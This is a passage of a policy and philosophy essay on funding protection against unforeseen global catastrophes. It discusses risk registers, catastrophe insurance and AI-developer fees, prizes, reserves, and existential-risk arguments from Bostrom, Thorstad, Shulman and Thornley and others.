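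Boyd and Wilson consider Britain a better example because it publishes a detailed National Risk Register and a separate analysis of slower, chronic risks. But they complain that national assessments rarely explain their choice of scenarios, time horizons or discount rates, and they cite research showing that neighbouring European countries rate similar threats very differently. Even a longer list would omit threats that nobody had foreseen. The British register ranked pandemic influenza among the worst threats for years, and when a coronavirus arrived in 2020, the country's main pandemic plan was for influenza.

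Another of Boyd and Wilson's proposals is much better suited to unknown threats. It would define basic needs in law, including water, food, energy and communications, and require the government to keep supplying them at a minimum level during a global catastrophe. Most global catastrophes would disrupt trade, so a plan for managing without imported fuel would be useful in nearly all of them. An inspector could check how many days of farm fuel the country had stored. The law would have to set a number of days, because no government can promise supplies after every conceivable disaster.

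### What insurers can price

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent disasters because they pay for the damage. They can charge careful customers lower premiums or refuse to cover careless ones.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. One measure was the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly large claims.

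| Danger | Had insurers considered it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | The loss ratio was 32.4% in 2017, despite two major attacks |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, which proved more accurate than a government estimate of one per 20,000 |
| Pandemics | Life insurers had, but insurers of business interruption and cyberattacks had not | Life insurers coped fairly well with Covid-19, while the others had heavy losses |
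| Terrorism on the scale of September 11 | No, and they usually covered terrorism at no extra charge | Insured losses were $32.5 billion |

Trout concludes that insurers price known unknowns competently but that unknown unknowns take them by surprise. The nuclear case is impressive because the insurers had very few accidents to learn from. The cyber case is weaker because the loss ratio for cyber insurance leaves out claims made under property policies. The larger of the two 2017 attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, and the drug company Merck made its $1.4 billion claim under property policies.

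The distinction between the two kinds of threat is also partly circular, since the clearest sign that insurers had considered a risk is that they charged for it. Calling the September 11 attack an unknown unknown is generous to insurers. They failed to imagine an attack on that scale, but they knew about terrorism before 2001, and American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks that caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage.

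Insurers also cap what they will pay, so even when insurance works, it covers only part of the losses from a catastrophe. Adjusted for inflation, the pool that insures American nuclear power stations offers little more cover than it did in 1957. Insurers may also withdraw after a surprise. After September 11, many excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

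An insurer can't charge for a threat it hasn't thought of, so its customers get no financial reward for guarding against it. If the policy covers every cause, the insurer may still have to pay for the damage afterwards, but this doesn't prevent it. The nuclear insurance pool also inspects each power station and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. This encourages better engineering, which may prevent accidents that the inspectors never imagined.

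Trout recommends making the leading AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would buy it from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could use the developers' experts and pay for safety research. A developer would not be allowed to meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout accepts that any such scheme would work poorly for harms that are slow, widely spread or hard to trace to one company, as the damage from CFCs was.

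Some losses are too large for any private insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the US government cover them and charge AI developers a compulsory fee each time they train a large model. The government has done something similar for nuclear power, but it based the fee on a power station's maximum output, so operators could not reduce the fee by running the station more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts.

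The survey would give experts a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. Suppose they predict, on average, that 20% of them will say a particular disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening. If 30% say so, those who gave that answer would earn the bonus. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly, as long as enough others do too. Developers would want to understate the danger to keep their fees down, so the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

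The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add the most money to projects with broad support. Under the usual matching formula, $100 from a single developer gets no public money, while $25 from each of four developers gets $300. This gives companies a reason to fund research that helps all of them.

This proposal would probably work better than a flat fee for dangers that experts can describe. But the survey would cover only named disasters, so an unidentified one would not affect the fee. Experts could instead estimate the chance of any accident that kills more than a million people, but they would have little evidence about unknown causes. Trout also points out that governments could not pay compensation after an existential catastrophe. For that kind of disaster, the insurance would function as a tax on taking risks.

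### Prizes for averted disasters

Donors can reward people whom voters and employers overlooked. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, created the Future of Life Award in 2017 and gives $50,000 to each recipient or their family. The first award went posthumously to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The next year's award, also posthumous, went to Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

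A prize that arrives 55 years late gives people very little reason to act. It may do more by showing today's officials that somebody notices this kind of decision. But judges can award it only if they know what disaster the winner helped to avert.

In 2021 the charity gave the award to three people who had helped to protect the ozone layer. One was Joseph Farman, who led the British scientists whose routine measurements revealed the ozone hole. The award thus honoured broad detection, but Farman qualified only because the measurements had found something, and a scientist who keeps equally careful records of something that never goes wrong cannot win.

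A different prize could reward people for finding threats. Software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and a government could pay people who report credible dangers missing from its risk register. Judges could assess whether a danger was new and plausible without waiting for a disaster. This would turn some unknown unknowns into known ones, but it would also pay people to think of new ways to cause a catastrophe. Winter and colleagues mention that publishing research on dangerous germs can itself be hazardous, so the judges would have to keep some entries secret.

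### Protection with everyday benefits

The most dependable payers are people who want the protection for some other reason. Patients and hospitals will pay for faster diagnostic tests, and customers will buy electricity from a local power station every day. They also complain when the service fails, so regular use tests it without drills.

Seed collections show how an everyday benefit can support a more general protection. Plant breeders use them to develop new crops, and many collections store duplicates in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. The vault opened in 2008 to protect against the loss of a collection from almost any cause, so its founders did not need to predict the war in Syria that cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo. Those researchers made the first withdrawal from the vault in 2015.

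Everyday use can also deplete the protection. A hospital with spare beds will be under pressure to fill them, and full beds are no help in an emergency. In 2022 the US government began selling 180 million barrels from its emergency oil reserve to bring down prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the reserve later fell to its lowest level in about forty years. A legal minimum for the reserve would prevent this, but oil that nobody may sell brings no benefit in an ordinary year, so somebody would have to pay for it purely as protection.

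### Twenty attempts to act early

In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for historical examples of people who had acted on a severe and complex problem a decade or more ahead. To qualify, they had to have acted without experience of similar problems, wide scientific concern, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and scored all but one from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

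| What earned a high score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acting many years ahead | 20 |
| Having little feedback while developing a solution | 10 |
| Needing a complex prediction | 5 |
| Facing a new kind of threat | 3 |
| Facing a severe threat | 2 |
| Acting without support from the wider scientific community | 2 |
| Finding a solution specific to that threat | 2 |

The average score was 5.6, and the survey found no clear example. It called six cases promising and described five of them: Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break, preparations for solar storms that could damage power grids, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. The sixth is probably preparation at the Fukushima nuclear power station, which received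 the same rating for further research as three of the others.

Fleming's warning scored highest, at 7.11, partly because AI Impacts believed he gave it more than 20 years before anyone documented resistance to penicillin. In fact, doctors were already finding resistant bacteria in hospitals in the 1940s, so his warning was farsighted, but the danger was much closer than AI Impacts believed.

Somebody had identified the threat in all 20 cases, so the survey offers no example of an institution preparing decades ahead for an unidentified one. But its criteria were poorly suited to finding such an example. A solution lost points if people might have wanted it anyway, although that appeal is a strength in a general protection. For example, AI Impacts took the early withdrawal from the Svalbard vault, listed in the survey as the Nordic Gene Bank, as a sign that the vault might not be very specific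 to distant risks.

The survey's finding about feedback is more useful. The average score for acting without feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback had some. The Swiss, for example, planned their mountain defences in the Second World War by watching how other countries fought. Twenty quick judgements can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that institutions rarely keep preparing without some sign of whether they are doing it well. Drills could give them that feedback when they can't get it from the threat itself.

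### The danger of unlimited budgets

A government that agrees to pay for protection against threats nobody can name will find it hard to tell when it has paid enough. Suppose an analyst values each life at $10 million, which makes 8 billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. Ord puts the chance of an unforeseen existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 30. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the expected loss would average about $27 trillion a year. A programme that reduced this risk by a thousandth would be worth $27 billion a year, and one that reduced it by a millionth would be worth $27 million. Nobody can measure how much a programme reduces the risk, so its supporters can choose a figure that justifies the budget they want.

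Events will not show whether the programme works, because supporters can credit it for a quiet decade and blame a disaster on too little funding.

Companies that sell protection can take advantage of this. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of a decade the US government had spent nearly half the budget of its emergency medical stockpile on one company's anthrax vaccines. Meanwhile, officials had not replaced most of the respirators they handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Lobbyists won this spending for protection against a well-known germ, and they would have even more freedom with a threat that nobody could describe.

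Money can also be wasted without lobbying, because almost anything can count as general resilience. Boyd and Wilson cite a Finnish government report that includes education, defence and economic security among its measures for every scenario. These may all be worth funding, but together they cover much of what any government does.

A government could limit the problem by first fixing the total it spends on such protection, perhaps as a small share of its budget, and making programmes compete for the money. Officials swayed by a frightening new argument could then move money between programmes but not increase the total. Each programme would have to specify a failure it can handle, such as ninety days without imported fuel, and pass drills run by outsiders. Programmes that kept failing would lose their funding. The government would still have to judge how large the total should be, but the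 drills could show whether the protection worked.

Officials could also start by counting a safeguard's benefits against familiar threats. Suppose a reserve costs $100 million a year and prevents an average of $80 million a year in losses from droughts and floods. Its protection against unknown threats then has to be worth only the remaining $20 million a year, and the government can waste at most that much by overestimating those threats. Some refuges would fail this test and would be funded only if the government deliberately set aside money for them.

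Boyd and Wilson suggest having a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks supervise the spending, with enough independence to think beyond the next election. In a survey they cite, between 56% and 63% of New Zealanders supported reforms of this kind. But that independence would also make it harder for voters to stop the official from wasting money. Boyd and Wilson also want the government to publish the costs and benefits of each option and let citizens debate them, which should help as long as the official doesn't control both the programmes and the tests.

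Another possible safeguard is an expiry date, which Trout would include in the AI scheme, as Congress did in its programmes for terrorism insurance and nuclear accidents. Congress has renewed both several times, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a programme will end. The preparedness paradox could also lead legislators to let a good programme lapse because the disaster it prepares for hasn't happened. They should judge it by whether it passed its drills and whether another programme could do the same job for less.

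## How the case relates to existential-risk reasoning

Most of the case so far would apply to any large disaster. Writers on existential risk go further and claim that reducing the chance of the very worst disasters matters more than almost anything else people could do, because so many people could live in the future if those disasters are avoided. If they are right, protection against unidentified threats may be worthwhile even if it will almost certainly never be needed. But many of them also regard a world that stays as it is forever as a catastrophe, so their reasoning only partly supports protecting the status quo.

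### Small reductions in an enormous loss

Bostrom begins with the number of people who could still live. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, it has room for at least 10^16 more lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average:

10^16 × 0.00000001 = 10^8

A project with such a small effect would almost certainly make no difference, but on this calculation it is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Bostrom gets far larger numbers by including settlements in space and minds that run on computers, but his conclusion doesn't depend on them.

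The calculation assumes that a life is equally valuable whenever it is lived, and that creating a good life is as valuable as preserving one. Many people reject this. Bostrom points out that other moral views also condemn extinction. For example, people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors handed down, an idea close to Burke's partnership between generations. Such a duty is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't imply that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point matters more than the lives of millions of people today.

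Bostrom derives his maxipok rule from the astronomical numbers. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and accepts that people have other moral aims.

Maxipok supports general protection because only the total risk matters under it. A vaccine programme that lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points by stopping one known virus would be exactly as good as a food reserve that lowers it by the same amount by helping a little against dozens of threats, some of them unidentified. By the same standard, removing a known threat achieves nothing if doing so creates an equally large unknown one.

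Bostrom adds that we should expect more risk than any analysis has found, because the analysis may be wrong. If scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, there might still be a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if they have. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, like the one about lithium before the Castle Bravo test.

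Bostrom thinks reserves can reduce some of the smaller existential risks now, but that it is more important to build humanity's ability to handle larger risks later this century, through foresight, technology and international co-operation. These would also help against many threats, but they are much harder to test than a food reserve.

### When standing still is the catastrophe

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Civilisation might collapse for good, cycle endlessly between collapse and recovery, or stop progressing. He suggests that a stable world regime could stop progress by blocking new technology. A restriction on change could therefore cause the kind of catastrophe that maxipok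 is meant to avoid, if it covered enough technology and nobody could ever lift it.

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can sit on the launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in between it is burning fuel. If it slowed to hover, it would stay up a little longer and then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and get into space. He thinks humanity should likewise look for a safe path to a better position, even if that path is temporarily less stable than staying put.

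The comparison assumes that the present position is unsustainable, but whether it is depends on the annual risk. At 0.2% a year, a society that stood still would have only about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. At one in a million a year, its chance would be 99.9%, and standing still would look much more sensible. Bostrom would still object to standing still forever, however safe it was, because of everything humanity would miss.

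His reasoning is surprisingly favorable to temporary restrictions. On his time scale, even a delay of several million years is brief, so a fifty-year ban on a dangerous technology would be a tiny loss if it made a good future slightly more likely. People alive now have more reason to object, because some of them could die waiting for a cure that the ban delays.

Bostrom also has a reason to protect society's ability to correct mistakes. He thinks people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should keep their options open until they understand more.

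### A safer world that is worth less

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Maxipok can recommend doing harm. In its example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that this will happen this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

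If civilisation without the world government would be worth 100 units, refusing it and accepting the 1% risk gives an expected value of 99, compared with 95 under the world government. Maxipok still recommends the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok would give better advice if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or almost perfect, since the only thing worth doing would then be to avoid the worthless ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Its defenders can argue that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually become an excellent one. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care. Groups with different values might also divide the future's resources, and the result could be anywhere between worthless and perfect.

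Someone could instead defend maxipok by arguing that extinction is permanent, while the effects of everything else fade. Critics reply that some arrangements could also become permanent this century. For example, a government could use advanced AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely, keeping backup copies of the AI to make sure its goals never changed. These critics suggest postponing irreversible decisions, spreading power more widely, and making major treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

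The example depends on the loss lasting as long as civilisation does. If the world government fell after a thousand years and civilisation lasted for millions of years, the government's harm would be small compared with a 1% chance of extinction. People designing protection against unknown threats should therefore worry most about safeguards that nobody could later remove.

### Whether to aim only at extinction

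Bostrom's figures might suggest that we should spend money only on threats that could kill everyone. A plague that killed a billion people would be terrible, but if civilisation recovered, most of the 10^16 future lives in his estimate could still be lived.

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the same weight to the distant future but wants to prevent smaller catastrophes too. He thinks disasters that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely than extinction, except perhaps from AI, and that civilisation might not fully recover from them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a century has a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 0.2% chance of extinction. If civilisation failed to recover from the smaller disaster 2% of the time, the disaster would threaten humanity's future as much as extinction does, because 10% × 2% =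 0.2%.

Past catastrophes provide little evidence about the chance of recovery. By the estimates Beckstead uses, the Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so could not interrupt it. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed about 5% or less.

Experts also disagree about what started that progress. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some kind of industrialisation was almost inevitable once people could pass on enough knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed the main centres of science could stop progress for a very long time. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who has never grown a tree. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches,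 that person could not be confident it would still grow to full size.

Beckstead quotes an opposing view from Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of an AI research institute, who argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them would survive a nuclear war or a plague in bunkers to preserve the species, whereas a superintelligent machine could hunt survivors down. This is a good reason to treat AI differently from those risks. But a few thousand people in bunkers would preserve the species and might still not rebuild a civilisation.

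Beckstead's approach suits unidentified threats because nobody can know in advance how many people such a threat would kill. A food reserve that keeps society working could help in either kind of disaster, while a refuge is useful only in the rarer kind.

### What one safer century is worth

The astronomical argument also assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will probably survive for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad tests this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from Ord.

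In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth (0.8/0.2)v = 4v. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

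Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

Halving a 20% risk for one century is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving a 2% risk. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk means people have more danger to remove but a shorter future to save.

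Making this century safer can therefore never be worth more than v, which is far less than the value implied by Bostrom's figures but still large. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by a thousandth would be worth 800 million of those years, and cutting it by a trillionth would be worth less than one. In this model, protection is still an excellent investment if it is effective, but not if it almost certainly achieves nothing.

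A lasting reduction is worth much more. If people halved the risk from 20% to 10% in every century, the future would be worth 0.9/0.1 = 9v instead of 4v. The gain of 5v is ten times what they would get from halving the risk for one century. The general formula for a permanent cut is

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

Thorstad stresses that this gain can also be modest when the risk is high. Cutting the risk in every century from 20% to 18% adds only five-ninths of v.

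The difference matters for unidentified threats. If inventors keep creating new dangers, removing one known threat leaves later generations exposed to all the others. An institution that kept finding dangers and correcting mistakes would also help against threats that do not exist yet. It would not have to last forever to be worth far more than a single safer century:

| How long people halve a 20% risk | Gain in the value of the future |
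|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.5v |
| 5 centuries | 2.0v |
| 10 centuries | 3.3v |
| Forever | 5.0v |

Ten centuries of protection would provide about two-thirds of the full benefit, because even with the lower risk humanity has only a 35% chance of surviving that long. But very few institutions have lasted that long, and a government can let a grain reserve run down in ten years. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk in the distant future.

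### Whether the danger will pass

The model leaves out growth, but future centuries may be worth more than this one because more people will be alive and they may live better. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth can therefore make the value of reducing risk astronomical again, but mainly for people who think the risk is already low.

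The strongest defence of the astronomical argument is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", a dangerous period that begins when a civilisation gains powerful technology and ends if it learns to control it. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the perils and much lower afterwards:

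| Length of the dangerous period | Value if the later risk is 1% a century | Value if the later risk is 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The length of the period matters so much because people have to survive all of it to benefit. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should take great care that weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did.

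Thorstad finds no good reason to expect a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. Settling Mars would help against asteroids, but most writers think the worst risks come from people, and people could carry an engineered plague to Mars. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For instance, people who could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

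The first premise of the case for general protection is that new technology will keep producing unidentified threats. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to expect the danger to continue, which makes a short time of perils less plausible. But Bostrom suggests that a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous inventions left to discover. Nobody can check this today, but people who share his view don't need to be sure of it. Someone who gave the best case in the table just a 10% chance should value the reduction at about 16v, 160 times its value in the simple model.

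### Counting only people alive now

Governments can also justify prevention without considering the distant future, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think they should. A government that took the astronomical argument literally would impose enormous burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley instead use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety.

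They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

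Their proposed package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of sewage for new germs, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit to Americans as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 5 in 9 people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about | 0.055 percentage points |
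| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share of this that goes to Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |

Even the last figure is well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley also chose cautious inputs. They used the lowest value of a life in the US Department of Transportation's range and a high discount rate, and they didn't count the benefits to foreigners or of preventing smaller disasters. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

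The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest number in the case. It is defended by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in the ways people are uncertain about this one, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so on the cautious inputs there isn't much room for error.

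Refuges do badly in this kind of analysis because they would save very few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods" and suggest that governments should spend on them only what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. At the higher of his two prices, Jebari's refuge would cost about twelve years of that money.

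Citizens' willingness to pay could grow. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that almost wiped out humanity. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, 50% did.

### If nobody can estimate the risk

The same calculation is much less useful for unidentified threats, because officials would need to know how large the risk is and how much a programme would reduce it. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance per century is about 0.34% per decade. If every such catastrophe killed at least 5 billion people, a $400 billion programme would have to remove about 18% of that risk to break even. If the risk is instead 0.1% per century, as Pamlin and Armstrong estimate, removing all of it would be worth only about $65 billion. The programme could therefore look like a good investment or a very bad one,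 depending on which guess officials believed.

Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem for pandemics by relying on a disaster that has already happened, so they don't need to forecast an unprecedented one. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century. Lowering the chance from 1% to 0.8% a year would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost.

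One pandemic in a century is weak evidence of the true rate, but if the rate were half that, the same proportional cut would still be worth $16 billion a year. Any protection the same measures give against unidentified threats would come at no extra cost.

### Why more danger can mean less prevention

Warning people about extinction seems like an obvious way to persuade them to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use an economic model to explain how it could do the opposite. People in the model discount future benefits because they may not be around to enjoy them. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying and M is the yearly chance of human extinction, a selfish person values a benefit one year away at

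(1 − m) × (1 − M)

of what it would be worth now. People who care about their descendants can mostly ignore m, because if they die, their children will get the benefit instead. With a constant population, this leaves just 1 − M. Having children is no protection against extinction, so even the most devoted parents have to discount for it.

If people think the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, they should count about 95% of the benefit of a sea wall that will be useful in fifty years, but only about 60% if they come to think the risk is 1% a year. The same applies to research that might eventually make extinction less likely. A society that neglects the danger can therefore become more endangered, which makes it more impatient and even less willing to deal with the danger.

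Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe that a project will lower the risk of extinction can approve it and become more patient at the same time. This exception covers a lot of prevention, since few people would fund prevention they expected to fail. But it is hardest to apply to unidentified threats, because years without a catastrophe provide so little evidence that protection works.

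The effect may also be small in practice. A review that Growiec and Prettner cite found that people in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year on average, so another percentage point for the risk of extinction would hardly be noticeable. Their model explains how fear could discourage prevention, but they did not test whether it does.

### Consequences nobody has imagined

The last objection is that the first premise also counts against the policies it is supposed to support. If people are unaware of many dangers, they are probably also unaware of many effects of their own protective measures. One of those effects could outweigh everything they have considered, so they might not know whether a measure does more good than harm.

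Early refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases, and leaks killed people. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs as a safer replacement, without knowing that they would damage the ozone layer.

There is no good reason to expect unknown benefits and unknown harms to cancel out exactly. New technologies have often caused unexpected harm, which suggests that the unknown harms are larger. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which would make them too suspicious of new measures. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these considerations.

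A decision-maker can at least make her guess about the unknown explicit. In the mathematical model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), she assigns a value, v*, to learning something unforeseeable. Each action a has a probability ξ(a) of leading to such a discovery. Looking only one step ahead, the value of an action is

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × the expected value of the outcomes she can describe

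Suppose a newly engineered crop seems worth 10 units as protection against famine, with a 5% chance of an unforeseeable result, and a grain reserve seems worth 6, with a 1% chance. If she sets v* at −50, the crop is worth 7.0 and the reserve about 5.4, so she should choose the crop. If she sets it at −100, the values fall to 4.5 and about 4.9, so she should choose the reserve.

The model doesn't determine which value is right. Track records can help estimate the probabilities, since people know far more about storing grain than about new ways of cooling the planet. This favours old and simple protections when the known benefits are similar.

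Some longtermists reply that people should preserve their options so that better-informed generations can deal with problems nobody has thought of yet. Governments, for example, phased out CFCs once they understood the damage. But this reply assumes that future people will use their options well, which nobody knows. An intervention meant to preserve options could also remove them through unknown effects.

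A better reply is to claim less for the policy. Bostrom's argument depends on protection doing more good than harm over a billion years, and no past experience covers anything close to that period. Shulman and Thornley's argument depends on it saving lives within a decade, for which there is much better evidence. A government could set aside the consequences that nobody can assess and base its decision on the rest, which some philosophers call "bracketing".

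Critics consider it arbitrary to leave out unknown long-term consequences, since these may be far larger than the ones counted. But leaving a grain store empty also has unknown long-term consequences, and they are no easier to assess than those of filling it. A known reason to fill it is that people would otherwise go hungry after a bad harvest.
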